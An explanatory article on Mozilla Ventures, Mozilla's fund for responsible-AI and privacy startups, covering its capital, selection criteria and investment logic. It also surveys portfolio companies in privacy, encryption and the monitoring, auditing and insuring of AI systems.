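# Mozilla Ventures: Mozilla's fund for responsible AI and privacy startups

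## What the fund is, where its money comes from and how it chooses companies

Mozilla Ventures is the venture capital fund of Mozilla, the nonprofit-controlled group that makes the Firefox web browser. It buys small stakes in young technology companies whose products fit the Mozilla Manifesto, a list of principles for the internet that includes privacy, openness and people's control over their own experience online. Mozilla announced the fund in November 2022 with an initial $35 million. By early 2026 the fund had made about 55 investments, in fields such as artificial intelligence (AI), privacy and online safety.

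Like any venture fund, Mozilla Ventures uses money from limited partners (investors who supply capital but do not run the fund) to buy shares in startups. It invests mostly in the pre-seed and seed rounds, when a company may have little more than a prototype. The larger Series A round usually follows. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the fund has to wait until someone buys the startup or it lists on a stock exchange. Many startups never reach either point, so a venture fund depends on a few large successes to cover the losses from its failures.

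The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, is the parent of Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox; MZLA, which makes the email program Thunderbird; Mozilla.ai, which builds tools for developers of open-source AI; and the venture fund. In its annual report, Mozilla (2025) says that a nonprofit parent keeps every company to the public interest and can spend the profits on its charitable purpose. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, Mozilla (2025) says that about 85% of the group's revenue comes from deals with search companies and lists that dependence among its weaknesses.

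### From a pilot to a fund

The fund grew out of a brief trial a couple of years before its launch, in which Mozilla ran a support programme for startups, found mentors for them and offered pre-seed investments to dozens of companies. Hundreds of founders and teams came forward with ideas that seemed to fit. Mark Surman, then executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, wrote in the fund's founding post that the trial had shown there were plenty of such founders and that they had trouble finding investors and mentors who shared their aims (Mozilla, 2022).

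Mozilla (2022) announced the fund in Lisbon on 2 November 2022. The fund had already invested in three companies: the medical-data company Secure AI Labs, the anti-harassment app Block Party and the password manager heylogin. Lucid Capitalism, a group of specialists in venture capital and social and environmental standards, helped design the fund. Axios' *Mozilla launches $35 million venture fund*, one of the few outside reports on the launch, presented the fund as a way to find revenue beyond Firefox as well as to back responsible startups.

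Mozilla called the $35 million "initial" because it expected other investors to add to it. Surman wrote that Mozilla was talking to potential co-investors and that the fund would grow through partnerships with them. Two years later, *Financing an Open Internet*, by Mozilla's finance and operating chiefs, Muhlheim and Plohman, described Mozilla as the sole partner in this first fund. This means no outside investor can press the fund to sell early or drop its principles, but also that none has backed its judgement with money.

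Mohamed Nanabhay, the managing partner, came from the Media Development Investment Fund, which invests in independent news media, where he was deputy chief executive. Before that, he spent nearly a decade at the broadcaster Al Jazeera, founded a listings website in Qatar that was acquired in 2012, and sat on the Mozilla Foundation's board. The other partner, Adam Mullinax, has a more conventional background in private equity and early-stage investing. Saayeli Mukherji Bruni, the fund's principal, previously invested at the seed firm Founder Collective and worked for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found, according to a Mozilla Ventures staff profile.

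As of mid-2026, Mozilla lists three directors for the fund, all of them Mozilla insiders. Amy Keating is chief operating officer of the whole Mozilla group, and Surman is now its president. Bob Lisbonne, a longtime Mozilla director, is a former venture capitalist who ran browser development at Netscape, the company Mozilla grew out of.

### Capital, accounts and the number of investments

The portfolio grew from 3 companies at launch to 45 by late 2024. Muhlheim and Plohman reported that the fund had by then invested $12.7 million on four continents, in cheques averaging about $275,000. Mozilla counted ten new companies in 2025, and *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for ‘good AI’*, Mozilla Ventures' account of an investors' call in early 2026, put the total at about 55. These figures are consistent, but they all seem to come from Mozilla. They imply that the fund slowed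 from roughly twenty new companies a year to ten.

The fund has kept investing since, and later in 2026 it reported joining a $9 million seed round for Era, which makes a software platform for AI gadgets. Mozilla Ventures' front page, *Investing in founders that push the internet*, carries this news but doesn't give a newer total or mention a second fund. Mozilla's strategy uses the name "Fund I", which suggests that Mozilla has at least considered a successor.

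Mozilla Ventures has the usual legal structure of a fund with a separate manager. Altss' *Mozilla Ventures*, a commercial database, lists the manager as Mozilla Ventures Management, PBC, a state-registered investment adviser in San Francisco. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The manager's status does not imply that the startups the fund backs are public benefit corporations too.

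The value of the fund's holdings is harder to establish. The fund publishes no accounts of its own, so outsiders have to rely on the group's audited statements and the Foundation's Form 990, the annual return that US nonprofits file with the tax authority. The Libre News, a site about open-source software, went through these documents for 2023. Its analysis calls for caution because it dates the fund's launch to 2021, a year early, and makes two larger claims that are hard to reconcile with Mozilla's other figures.

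One entry lists $24 million that the Foundation received from Mozilla Ventures in 2023, and another $10 million from Mozilla.ai, as a gift, grant or capital. The money almost certainly went the other way. The fund was barely a year old, and its only source for $24 million was the capital Mozilla had just supplied. Mozilla.ai had no revenue. If the Foundation was in fact the one paying, the fund had received at least $24 million of its $35 million by the end of 2023, much more than it had spent on startups.

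The Libre News also treats a line in the audited accounts, for investments that have no public market, as the fund's portfolio. That line was $15.9 million for 2022 and $21.2 million for 2023. Most of the 2022 figure must belong to something else, because the fund had announced only three small investments by November 2022 and had spent $12.7 million in all two years later. The accounts describe the line as covering "direct and indirect investments" in early-stage companies, which could well include stakes in other managers' funds. The line therefore doesn't show the carrying value of Mozilla Ventures (the value at which the accounts record its shares), and its rise in 2023 does not establish that the fund's startups gained value.

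### How the fund chooses

In *Backing bold ideas*, Nanabhay names three areas in which the fund looks for companies: trustworthy AI, healthy communities, and security and privacy. Trustworthy AI is Mozilla's term for AI that respects people's agency and whose makers can be held to account. Mozilla Ventures will invest anywhere in the world, in companies that sell to businesses or to consumers, and occasionally goes outside its themes or into later rounds when a company strongly fits the mission. The launch announcement described investments from seed to Series A, but by late 2024 the portfolio ranged from pre-seed to Series D, a round for companies that are already large.

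Within these areas, according to Surman, the fund first considers the founders' values and their vision for the product. It then examines the team, the product and the business, as any other investor would. A company has to pass both tests. Mozilla calls this a double bottom line, meaning that it judges an investment by its effect on the mission and by its financial result.

The fund uses the Manifesto to judge whether a company fits its mission, and Mozilla says this was a formal part of decisions throughout the first fund. The 2025 strategy stresses the principles that Mozilla thinks matter most in the age of AI, including human agency, decentralisation, open source and a balance between commercial and public benefit. It is less clear what a company must do to satisfy them. At launch Mozilla asked that a product advance "one or more" of the Manifesto's values, which as written is easy to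 meet, since almost any security product helps privacy. A company could also serve one principle and violate another, for instance by protecting its users' data with software that nobody outside the company can inspect. How strict the test is depends on how the fund settles such conflicts, and Mozilla's descriptions of the test include no scoring method and no example of a company that failed.

The strategy sets targets for Mozilla's own organisations but no comparable ones for the startups in the fund. Mozilla wants each of its operating organisations to have a flagship AI product that advances the Manifesto, and it wants revenue from sources other than search to grow by 20% a year. The revenue measure excludes investment returns, so a large gain for the fund would not count towards that target.

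When it invests, the fund may also use a side letter, a short agreement signed alongside the investment that adds terms between one investor and the company. Mozilla describes its side letters as "a lightweight tool for aligning with founders" and says that they have influenced how it manages its whole portfolio. It does not say how many companies have signed one, what they promise, whether the promise outlasts a change of owner, or what happens if a company breaks it. The terms could be as mild as requiring a startup to report each year on how it follows the Manifesto, or as strong as letting Mozilla block a sale of user data. "Lightweight" suggests milder terms, but this is an inference from one word.

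### The reasoning behind the fund

Surman's founding post and Mozilla's later publications together argue that founders with these values exist but lack investors who share them, that their companies can succeed commercially, and that enough such companies would change the industry.

The easiest part of the fund's case to accept is that founders who share Mozilla's values exist. Hundreds of teams came to the pilot, and the fund has since found about 55 investments that it considers a match. This is Mozilla's own count, and founders who want its money have good reason to say they share its values, but a good number probably do even after generously allowing for that. It is unclear how many will keep to their values once customers and later investors want something else.

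The shortage of investors is more doubtful, at least as a general claim. Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring AI systems in use, raised $30 million in its Series C round from investors that included Mozilla Ventures and three conventional venture firms, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Lux Capital and Insight Partners. Two other firms, Abstract Ventures and BoxGroup, led Era's seed round. Both companies had other willing investors, and it is hard to believe that either round would have failed without Mozilla.

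Other parts of the field seem to have less money. On the investors' call in early 2026, participants complained that public-interest AI projects struggle to find funding, and one argued that building a safe and auditable platform takes longer than the five to seven years that investors allow. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, was preparing a vehicle for AI safety and assurance (testing and auditing AI systems so that others can rely on them), which suggests that it saw a gap too. Mozilla's claim was about *aligned* investors, so a round full of ordinary venture money does not refute it. But if a startup can raise money elsewhere, the fund has to contribute through its name, its contacts and whatever protection it gives the mission. It does have contacts to offer, having brought together 50 founders from 30 of its companies at the Mozilla Festival in November 2025.

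Protection is harder, because a shareholder with 1% or 2% of a company can protect very little by voting. Founders and the lead investors normally hold the board seats. Later investors negotiate their own rights, and many shareholder agreements contain a "drag-along" clause, which lets a majority that wants to sell force the minority to sell as well. Mozilla argues that its own companies stay true to the public interest because a nonprofit controls them. The fund has no such control over the startups. It can choose founders carefully, argue with them, and hold them to a side letter for as long as the letter binds. A contract can give a small shareholder more power than its votes do, such as a veto over one kind of decision, but outsiders can't tell whether Mozilla has asked for such power without seeing the terms.

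Surman cited Mozilla itself, along with WordPress, Hugging Face, ProtonMail and Kickstarter, as proof that companies with these ideals can succeed commercially. The examples show that such success is possible but not how common it is, since the list leaves out companies with the same ideals that failed. Mozilla is also an awkward example, because most of Firefox's revenue has come from search companies, and in 2024 Mozilla Corporation gave up two attempts at something new, its social network and its virtual-reality product Hubs.

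These figures are rough illustrations, not the fund's actual results. Divided equally among 55 companies, $35 million would be about $640,000 each, before fees and follow-on investments, which an investor makes to maintain its share as a company grows. The fund's actual cheques have been smaller. Fifty-five cheques of $275,000 would total about $15 million, leaving about $20 million for follow-ons, running costs and new companies.

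Suppose the fund invests $275,000 in a startup worth $10 million including the new money. It owns 2.75%. If three later rounds each reduce that share by a fifth, the fund is left with about 1.4% and receives about $14 million if the company sells for $1 billion. With a stake of exactly 1%, it would receive $10 million. Either would be an excellent return on a single investment, but less than half the size of the fund. With 1% stakes, the fund would need its companies to sell for a combined $3.5 billion to recover Mozilla's $35 million. Late-stage investments hardly help, because $275,000 buys less than 0.03% of a company worth $1 billion. Even if the company's value rose tenfold, the fund would receive under $3 million.

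It is too early to check any of this against results. Mozilla hopes the fund will refill its reserves and ideally enlarge them. It allows 10 to 12 years per fund, which puts the end of this one between 2032 and 2035. Until then, a higher valuation in a company's new funding round is encouraging but doesn't give Mozilla money to spend.

The argument depends most on its last step, that a set of good companies can change the industry, and this step has the least evidence. Mozilla's *Evolving Together* defends making many small investments by arguing that big companies reinvent themselves by consolidating, whereas Mozilla means to "fan out, find allies, and look for cracks in the system". It suggests that one of Mozilla's 45 companies could become the next Firefox or the next Linux. The obvious objection is that the fund is small. Fiddler raised almost as much in one round as the $35 million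 Mozilla has set aside for the entire fund, which is about 2.5% of the $1.4 billion in reserves that Mozilla (2025) reports. Katy Knight of Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation that works on technology and society, said on the investors' call that impact investors cannot compete with the large technology companies because they do not have the capital.

Mozilla could argue that Firefox was also small and mattered more because of the movement around it than because of its budget, but the comparison only partly holds, because Mozilla built Firefox and could decide what the browser did. With a percent or two of somebody else's company, it has to hope that the founders make the same decisions it would. A better argument might be that a small fund can attract larger ones by showing that such companies are worth backing. Surman's plan to bring in co-investors would have been an early test of that,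 but as of the last report, in late 2024, Mozilla was still the fund's only investor.

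## Privacy, security and online safety companies

Mozilla announced the fund together with three companies, Block Party, heylogin and Secure AI Labs. DeleteMe, a service that removes personal data from the web, bought Block Party in March 2026. heylogin still sells its password manager. Secure AI Labs changed its name and moved to different customers, and its recent history is hard to trace.

### Patient data and business passwords

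Secure AI Labs began in 2017 at MIT, where Anne Kim and other researchers needed patient records and found hospitals sending them through outdated file transfers or on hard drives in the post. Once a copy had left the hospital, nobody there could follow what happened to it. MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Array Insights* (2024), a friendly profile from an MIT programme that the company belongs to, explains how its platform avoids this. The company sends a researcher's AI model to the hospital, trains it there and returns the updated model, so the records never leave. (This is federated learning, the speciality of Flower, another company in the portfolio.)

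That protects the hospital, but it leaves the researcher exposed because the model now runs on somebody else's computer. The company therefore runs the model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't see into. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker, and a trained model can retain traces of the records it learned from.

Finding customers seems to have been harder than building the technology. Kim first wanted patients to control their own genetic data, which she described as "23andMe plus blockchain", but getting them involved was difficult. Sales to drug companies and hospitals were slow because the company had to match each buyer with a hospital that held the right data. It then turned to patient advocacy groups, which keep large registries for particular diseases, and by June 2024 it was approaching individual patients again.

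Secure AI Labs raised $4.7 million, according to its announcement *SAIL Announces $4.7 Million Seed Fundraising Round*, and renamed itself Array Insights. An undated profile on Coruzant, a small technology site, describes Tallulah, an AI product for advocacy groups. No clear public record shows whether the company was still operating in late 2026.

heylogin, a German company, has a narrower aim and a clearer record. Most password managers lock a user's passwords behind a master password, which has to be complex and which the user must type regularly. heylogin relies on the security chip in the user's phone instead, and the user swipes on the phone to log in. A business could get a similar result from single sign-on, where one company account opens many services. But Schürmann (2022), in *€900,000 pre-seed round for heylogin to abolish passwords*, argued that this more than doubles a firm's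 software budget and that many websites don't support it. heylogin, which Schürmann co-founded, works with the passwords that websites already use, so no website has to change anything or give its consent. The weak point moves to the phone: anyone who can unlock it may be able to log in.

In September 2022, Schürmann reported that more than 900 organisations regularly used heylogin. A later, undated company page, *German IT security, convenient and secure*, puts the number above 1,100. Both counts are the company's own. Mozilla's add-on directory provides better evidence that the product is still active, as it shows an update to heylogin's Firefox extension on 1 July 2026.

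heylogin also has some outside support for its security. FZI, a German computer science institute, examined the version of January 2026 with a test scheme from an earlier study of ten password managers for Germany's federal IT security office. That study had left heylogin out, and the company asked for a test of its own. In its summary of the results, heylogin's *Unabhängige Sicherheitsbewertung nach BSI-Prüfschema*, the company says that it cannot see its customers' passwords. An institute's test is worth more than a company's word, although a company that requests a test can usually decide whether to publicise it.

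heylogin says that it bases its values on the Mozilla Manifesto. Yet the licence of its Firefox extension reserves all rights, so outsiders may not reuse or adapt the code as they could with open-source software, which the Manifesto favours. This is the kind of conflict between principles that Mozilla's selection test leaves open.

### Block Party and its dependence on Twitter

Tracy Chou, an engineer who had worked at Quora and Pinterest, built Block Party after her campaigning for women in technology drew stalkers and harassers. The original product, launched in February 2020, worked on Twitter much like an email spam filter. Users set rules for who could reach them. They could screen out accounts that were new, had few followers or lacked a profile photo, or admit only people they followed and anyone those people followed. Block Party muted everyone else and moved their mentions to a separate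 folder, which the user could read later, ignore or ask a friend to check. If a post set off a wave of abuse, the user could block its author and everyone who had liked or shared it.

These rules were based on the sender rather than the message, so they were easy to understand but made mistakes. A Consumer Reports writer who faced a barrage of abusive tweets found that a strict setting caught nearly all of them but also hid some people the writer would have wanted to hear from. A harasser with an old account and many followers could presumably still get past the looser rules.

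Block Party did all this through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software read Twitter's data and act on users' accounts. Twitter could limit, charge for or withdraw that access. Block Party's *The Block Lists tool blocked some likers or retweeters* explained to users that Twitter's standard limits already held each block list to 5,000 accounts. But the two companies were on good terms, and Twitter supplied the data free under a contract. In return, it got an anti-harassment tool that its own engineers didn't have to build.

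In *Towards a social media ecosystem that prioritizes user control*, Chou (2022) announced a $4.8 million seed round that September, with Twitter's director of machine learning ethics among the investors. She wrote that products like hers need public demand, a way to make money and API access. She said Twitter was "leading the charge" on access.

Elon Musk took over Twitter the following month, and Mozilla announced its investment in Block Party on 2 November. The contract kept the app running until 31 May 2023, longer than many other Twitter tools. TIME reported that Twitter then wanted $42,000 a month for enough data to continue. Chou said in *Twitter Blocked Tracy Chou's Anti-Harassment App*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, that this was the starting price, for a tier that would not have covered Block Party's needs. Even that tier would have cost $504,000 a year, more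 than a tenth of the seed round.

The company shut the service down. Block Party (2023) told users that the filters would stop working and their folders would become read-only. It suggested copying some of the rules into Twitter's own settings, which could mute notifications but not collect the muted messages for review. Chou said in the interview that she had become less willing to post since losing the tool.

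Twitter was losing money and wanted to charge everyone who used its data, so it probably didn't intend to shut down safety tools. Chou thought demand from companies training AI had encouraged the new prices. Block Party also needed a lot of data to filter harassment, so it faced prices suited to a very different kind of customer. Reddit raised its prices at about the same time, and the developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading it, expected a bill of $20 million a year.

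Chou's account of why platforms leave these problems unsolved also helps explain why Block Party was so vulnerable. She said employees work towards targets, and a clearer settings page doesn't improve the metrics they are judged on. This leaves room for a business that works for the user, but it also means that a platform loses little if such a tool disappears. Block Party had allies in several teams at Twitter, but their goodwill was not enough once the company had a new owner and pricing policy.

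By then Chou's team had begun a second product, a browser extension first called Privacy Party. It scans a user's settings on a social network, recommends changes and makes them by clicking through the menus. It can, for example, hide Venmo payments from strangers or restrict who sees old Facebook photos. By October 2024 it had taken over the Block Party name, covered nine platforms and could delete old posts or block accounts in bulk, according to Block Party (2024). A Washington Post headline that November put the number of privacy settings it fixes at 223 (*You're overexposed online. Block Party fixes 223 privacy settings for you*, 2024).

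The Mozilla Foundation suggested that changing settings this way could be "more sustainable" than relying on an API. The extension needs no data contract, and no single platform can shut down the whole product, but platforms still control the pages it clicks on. In its list of known issues, Block Party says that it usually learns of changes only after they happen, and that a renamed setting or a new page often breaks its software. When Reddit reorganised its settings, all of Block Party's automations there failed for users with the new pages until the company issued a fix. Google removed the option to change who can see a profile picture, so the extension cannot change that setting.

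X, formerly Twitter, resists this kind of automation more directly. Block Party's *Limitations on X (Twitter)* says repeated blocking or deleting may cause slow pages, unresponsive clicks and forced logouts. X's developer rules prohibit browser automation outside its official API and threaten a permanent ban. The rules are addressed to apps that use the API and don't mention Block Party, so it is unclear how they apply to its extension. DeleteMe still listed X among the supported platforms when it bought Block Party.

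Block Party's original product screened strangers continuously, while the newer extension mainly reduces what strangers can find. Ethan Zuckerman, the podcast's host, compared the first to emergency care and the second to preventive medicine. Users under attack can still block accounts in bulk, but they no longer have the filter that hid abuse from them. Block Party survived by dropping that filter, which needed more cooperation from a platform than its other functions did.

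Chou would prefer the law to require that cooperation. California's privacy act lets people appoint an "authorised agent" to exercise some of their data rights, but it does not clearly oblige platforms to give the agent technical access. A New York bill introduced in 2023 would have explicitly required this. Platforms worry about a repeat of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an outside app. This is a reasonable worry, because software that reads one person's mentions also reads what other people wrote. But Chou pointed out that platforms offer APIs to advertisers, so they accept such risks when the business case is good enough.

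DeleteMe's purchase of Block Party gave the extension a larger owner. DeleteMe removes addresses and phone numbers from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details, while Block Party cleans up social media accounts. Chou wrote in her announcement that DeleteMe could bring the product to more people faster (Block Party, 2026). Neither company disclosed the price in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether Mozilla made or lost money. In *The Party is Just Getting Started*, a post last updated in September, DeleteMe's chief executive says the two products still operate independently (Shavell, 2026).

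The emphasis has also shifted from harassment towards fraud. DeleteMe (2026) presents Block Party largely as a way for organisations to protect employees from attackers who use personal details to trick them. Chou had planned to sell to employers since 2022, but back then she described online harassment as a workplace safety issue. The technology may help with both, but a buyer worried about fraud will probably ask for different features than someone being threatened by strangers would.

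Musubi and Cinder, two content moderation companies in the portfolio, avoid Block Party's problem by selling to platforms. Musubi uses AI to moderate content, and Mozilla Ventures joined its $5 million seed round in early 2025. Cinder makes software for the teams that review harmful material. A platform that pays for a tool has a reason to supply it with data. The platform also decides what the tool should remove, whereas Block Party left that choice to the user.

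### Encrypted messages and computing on hidden data

Germ Network makes a private messaging app that Nanabhay calls the first consumer application to use Messaging Layer Security (MLS). MLS provides end-to-end encryption, so only the participants' devices can read a message. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, created MLS, and Mozilla was a core member of the working group.

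MLS's main advance is in group chats. A group needs a shared key, and a new one whenever somebody leaves. Sending that key separately to everyone in a group of 1,000 would take 999 encrypted copies. MLS instead arranges the members in a tree, like the draw of a knockout tournament, with a secret at each junction and the group's key at the top. A member who changes the key replaces only the secrets on the path from their own place to the top, and encrypts each new secret for the neighbouring branch. In a well-filled tree of 1,000 people, that takes about ten encryptions. Frequent changes also limit the damage if someone copies the current keys from a device. The thief can't use them to read older messages, and loses access to new ones after the device refreshes its keys.

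Even with MLS, the service that delivers the messages may learn who writes to whom and when. Encryption doesn't protect a message if a thief has the unlocked phone or if the recipient passes the message on. The app also has to check that each key belongs to the right person, or a user may send an encrypted message to an impostor. Because the provider can't read the messages, its moderators can't look for abuse in them unless a participant reports it.

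In July 2025 Germ brought its encrypted chats to the social network Bluesky as a more secure alternative to Bluesky's own direct messages, according to Mozilla Ventures' blog. Germ's position is a little like Block Party's on Twitter, since it adds a feature the platform could one day build itself.

Encryption of this kind protects data sent between people, but the data normally has to be decrypted before anyone can analyse it. Roseman Labs, a Dutch company that Mozilla lists among its 2025 investments, sells software for analysing sensitive data while keeping it hidden. Secret sharing is a standard technique for this, although Roseman Labs' protocol may differ from the textbook version.

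Suppose two hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare disease they have between them, without revealing their own numbers. One has 12 and the other has 30. The first hospital splits 12 into 5, 9 and −2, and sends one piece to each of three servers. The second splits 30 into 11, 4 and 15 and does the same. Each server adds the two pieces it holds:

| | First server | Second server | Third server | Total |
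|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 5 | 9 | −2 | 12 |
| Second hospital | 11 | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Sum | 16 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

The servers publish only their sums, which add up to 42, and no server has seen either hospital's number. Real systems draw the pieces at random from a very large range, so a single piece reveals nothing about the original number. Each server can do addition alone, but multiplication requires the servers to exchange further messages, which makes complicated analyses slower.

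If all three servers pool their pieces, they can recover both numbers, so the secrecy depends on who runs them. Users have to trust the operators not to collude, rather than trust a chip maker to keep the data hidden, as they do with Secure AI Labs' enclaves. The method also can't detect whether a hospital entered a false number.

The answer can also reveal the numbers that the servers kept secret. If the first hospital has 12 patients and learns that the total is 42, it knows that the other has 30. With only two hospitals, the method hides the numbers from the servers but not from the hospitals. Adding more hospitals helps, but people can still work out individual numbers by comparing the answers to slightly different questions. Users therefore need rules about which questions anyone may ask, as well as the cryptography.

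## Companies that monitor, audit and insure AI systems

The fund's AI accountability companies mostly sell to organisations that build or use AI, rather than to the people it affects. Credo AI, Holistic AI and Trail make governance software that organisations use to list their AI systems, assess the risks and document that they follow the rules. Galtea tests AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, before they are released. Fiddler monitors systems in use, and Armilla assesses systems and arranges insurance against their mistakes. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan could be a customer of nearly all of these companies.

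### From an inventory to a compliance file

The bank would start with an inventory, since a large organisation may not know which AI systems its staff use. The entry for the loan model would list its purpose, its supplier, the data it uses and the person responsible for it. Credo AI sells such a registry for models, vendors and uses, and a tool for finding "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without approval.

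The bank then rates the model's risk. It would probably rate this one as high-risk, because the EU's AI Act treats most systems that judge people's creditworthiness that way. Credo AI was tracking around 430 types of risk by mid-2024, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Governance Startup Credo AI Gets $101 Million Valuation* (2024). For a loan model, the obvious risks are refusing people who would have repaid and making more mistakes about one group than another.

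Each risk needs a control. The bank might compare error rates between groups before release, have an employee review borderline refusals, and forbid changes to the model without approval. It keeps the test results, approvals and dates as evidence for a regulator or business partner. Navrina Singh, Credo AI's founder, calls this work "boring but essential", which seems fair. But a complete file shows only that somebody ran the tests. The bank still chooses which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept, and thorough records don't prevent it from choosing badly.

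Mozilla Ventures backed all three governance companies within a few months. Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced the Holistic AI investment in March without naming an amount or a round. In July the fund joined Credo AI's $21 million round. CrimsoNox Capital of Singapore led the round, which valued the company at $101 million, and FPV Ventures was the other new investor. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that already owned a stake in Credo AI, was also a customer, so its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected buyer's would be.

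Trail's round that month was much smaller, at €1.45 million, according to EU-Startups' *Munich-based trail secures €1.45 million pre-seed for its AI governance copilot* (2024). NP-Hard Ventures led it, and Mozilla Ventures took part. Collibra, which sells software for managing company data, bought Trail in October 2026, according to Stan's *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (2026). Companies that already keep a catalogue of their data may prefer to add their AI systems to it rather than buy a separate product, which would make it harder for the remaining independent governance companies to win customers.

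### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Galtea generates test cases and simulated users from a description of how an agent should behave. If a bank wanted an agent to answer questions about loans, one simulated customer might ask for somebody else's balance and another might give two different incomes. The software then scores the agent for invented answers, bias, toxicity and security weaknesses. Engineers don't have to write every case by hand, but the tests may miss anything the description leaves out.

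Galtea grew out of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where its founders had worked on evaluating language models. The Next Web's *Galtea raises $3.2M to help enterprises test AI agents* (2026) reported that 42CAP led the seed round in March 2026, joined by Mozilla Ventures and three earlier investors. Mozilla Ventures' *Building the Evaluation Layer for AI Agents* names the telecoms company Telefónica and the Spanish bank ABANCA as early customers and argues that developers without good test data are guessing.

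Tests before release can't cover everything that happens afterwards. Fiddler sells observability tools, which continuously measure a deployed system's inputs, outputs and errors, and tools that help explain individual predictions. Mozilla announced the fund's first investment in Fiddler in June 2023 but didn't disclose the amount (Mozilla, 2023). The fund invested again in Fiddler's $30 million Series C in January 2026. RPS Ventures led that round, and LG Technology Ventures was among the new investors (Associated Press, *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane*, 2026).

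The bank can't measure its loan model's mistakes straight away, because it may take years to learn who repays. It can see much sooner whether the applicants have changed. A common measure for this is the population stability index (PSI). For each group of applicants, take its share in use minus its share in testing, multiply by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, and add up the results:

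PSI = Σ (share in use − share in testing) × ln(share in use ÷ share in testing)

If applicants split 50/50 between groups A and B in testing and 70/30 in use, the index is 0.2 ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17. An index of zero means the split hasn't changed. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 is worth investigating, and a higher value is a large shift.

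The number does not tell the bank whether the change did any harm. Suppose the model is right about 95% of the applicants in group A and 75% of those in group B:

| | Share of group A | PSI | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 50% | 0 | 85% |
| In use, if A grows | 70% | 0.17 | 89% |
| In use, if B grows | 30% | 0.17 | 81% |

The index is the same whether the model gets better or worse. It can also stay at zero while the model's predictions are wrong, for example if a recession makes borrowers in both groups less likely to repay. It was also zero on the first day, when the model already treated group B worse. A drift alarm gives the bank a reason to investigate, but the bank still has to check the outcomes for each group.

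Nanabhay also listed three companies with related tools as holdings in late 2024. Themis AI, an MIT spin-out that the fund had backed by June 2023, makes software that estimates how uncertain a model is about its answers. Vera made software for controlling what goes into and comes out of AI models. Truepic helps people check where a photo or video came from and whether someone has altered it. The 2024 list does not show whether any of the three is still active and independent in late 2026.

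### What an Armilla policy pays for

Armilla assesses AI systems and sells two kinds of protection. Its performance warranty lets an AI vendor promise a customer that a product will meet agreed measures, and pays for the remedy if it doesn't. Its liability insurance covers a company when someone else claims that the company's AI caused them a loss. Armilla is a managing general agent, which means it writes policies on behalf of insurers. Lloyd's lists it as a coverholder in *Armilla AI*, meaning insurers in the Lloyd's of London market have authorised it to do this. Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex back the liability policies.

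It is unclear when Mozilla Ventures invested in Armilla AI. Armilla AI (2024) announced a $4.5 million seed round in February 2024, led by Mistral Venture Partners, but did not name Mozilla Ventures as an investor. *Seed funding round for Armilla AI raising $4M in February 2024* (2024), a page on the aggregator Startup Intros, lists the fund but gives the amount as $4 million. Armilla was in the fund's portfolio by the end of 2024, so the fund may have joined the round late or invested separately.

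When Armilla launched the liability policy in 2025, it covered an AI system's mistake only if the insurer judged that the system had performed worse than initially expected. Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a republished Financial Times article, gives the example of a chatbot that answers correctly 95% of the time at first and later only 85%. By the same logic, the policy would not have covered a chatbot that had been right 85% of the time from the start, even if its mistakes were just as costly. Chaucer refused systems that it thought too likely to break down.

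Armilla AI (2026) has since widened the cover to include bad decisions by agents, leaks of private data and some regulatory fines, and raised the limit to $25 million per organisation. Each model also has a limit of $5 million, according to Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. In one of the company's example claims, a purchasing agent falls below an agreed accuracy measure. In another, a retailer's chatbot promises refunds the retailer doesn't offer, with no mention of a decline in performance. A single error may therefore now be enough for some claims, depending on the policy's wording.

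Another of Armilla's examples resembles the drifting loan model. A lender's model misjudges applicants after its input data shifts, and a partner bank claims for its losses on the loans that the lender approved. An applicant whom the model wrongly refused could also be worse off and never find out why.

The policy mainly covers claims by others and investigations by regulators, so it generally doesn't cover a company's own lost sales. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) describes a joint arrangement in which Chaucer's cyber and technology policy covers breaches, ransomware and outages. Armilla's part applies when the AI's behaviour caused the loss and no cyber event occurred. The law firm Browne Jacobson read the 2025 policy as covering some well-known kinds of AI error, "although by no means all".

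Insurance advertisements also tend to promise more coverage than contracts provide. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and counted 30 threats that Armilla publicly presents as covered. They treat such counts as upper bounds on actual coverage because they worked from public materials, not signed policies.

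### Whether audits make AI safer

Customers' stories show that assessments help companies sell AI. On Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* page, the software company Private AI calls its warranty an asset in dealing with large customers. Another client, Accend, needed an independent audit to bid for a contract and praises Armilla for finishing it quickly. These clients may well have improved their products too, but their stories don't show that fewer people were harmed.

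Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The summary must include these ratios, but the law sets no pass mark.

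Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool or ignored the rules. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The law may have produced too few audits to show whether they make hiring fairer, but it does show that demand for audits depends on who decides when one is necessary and whether anybody checks.

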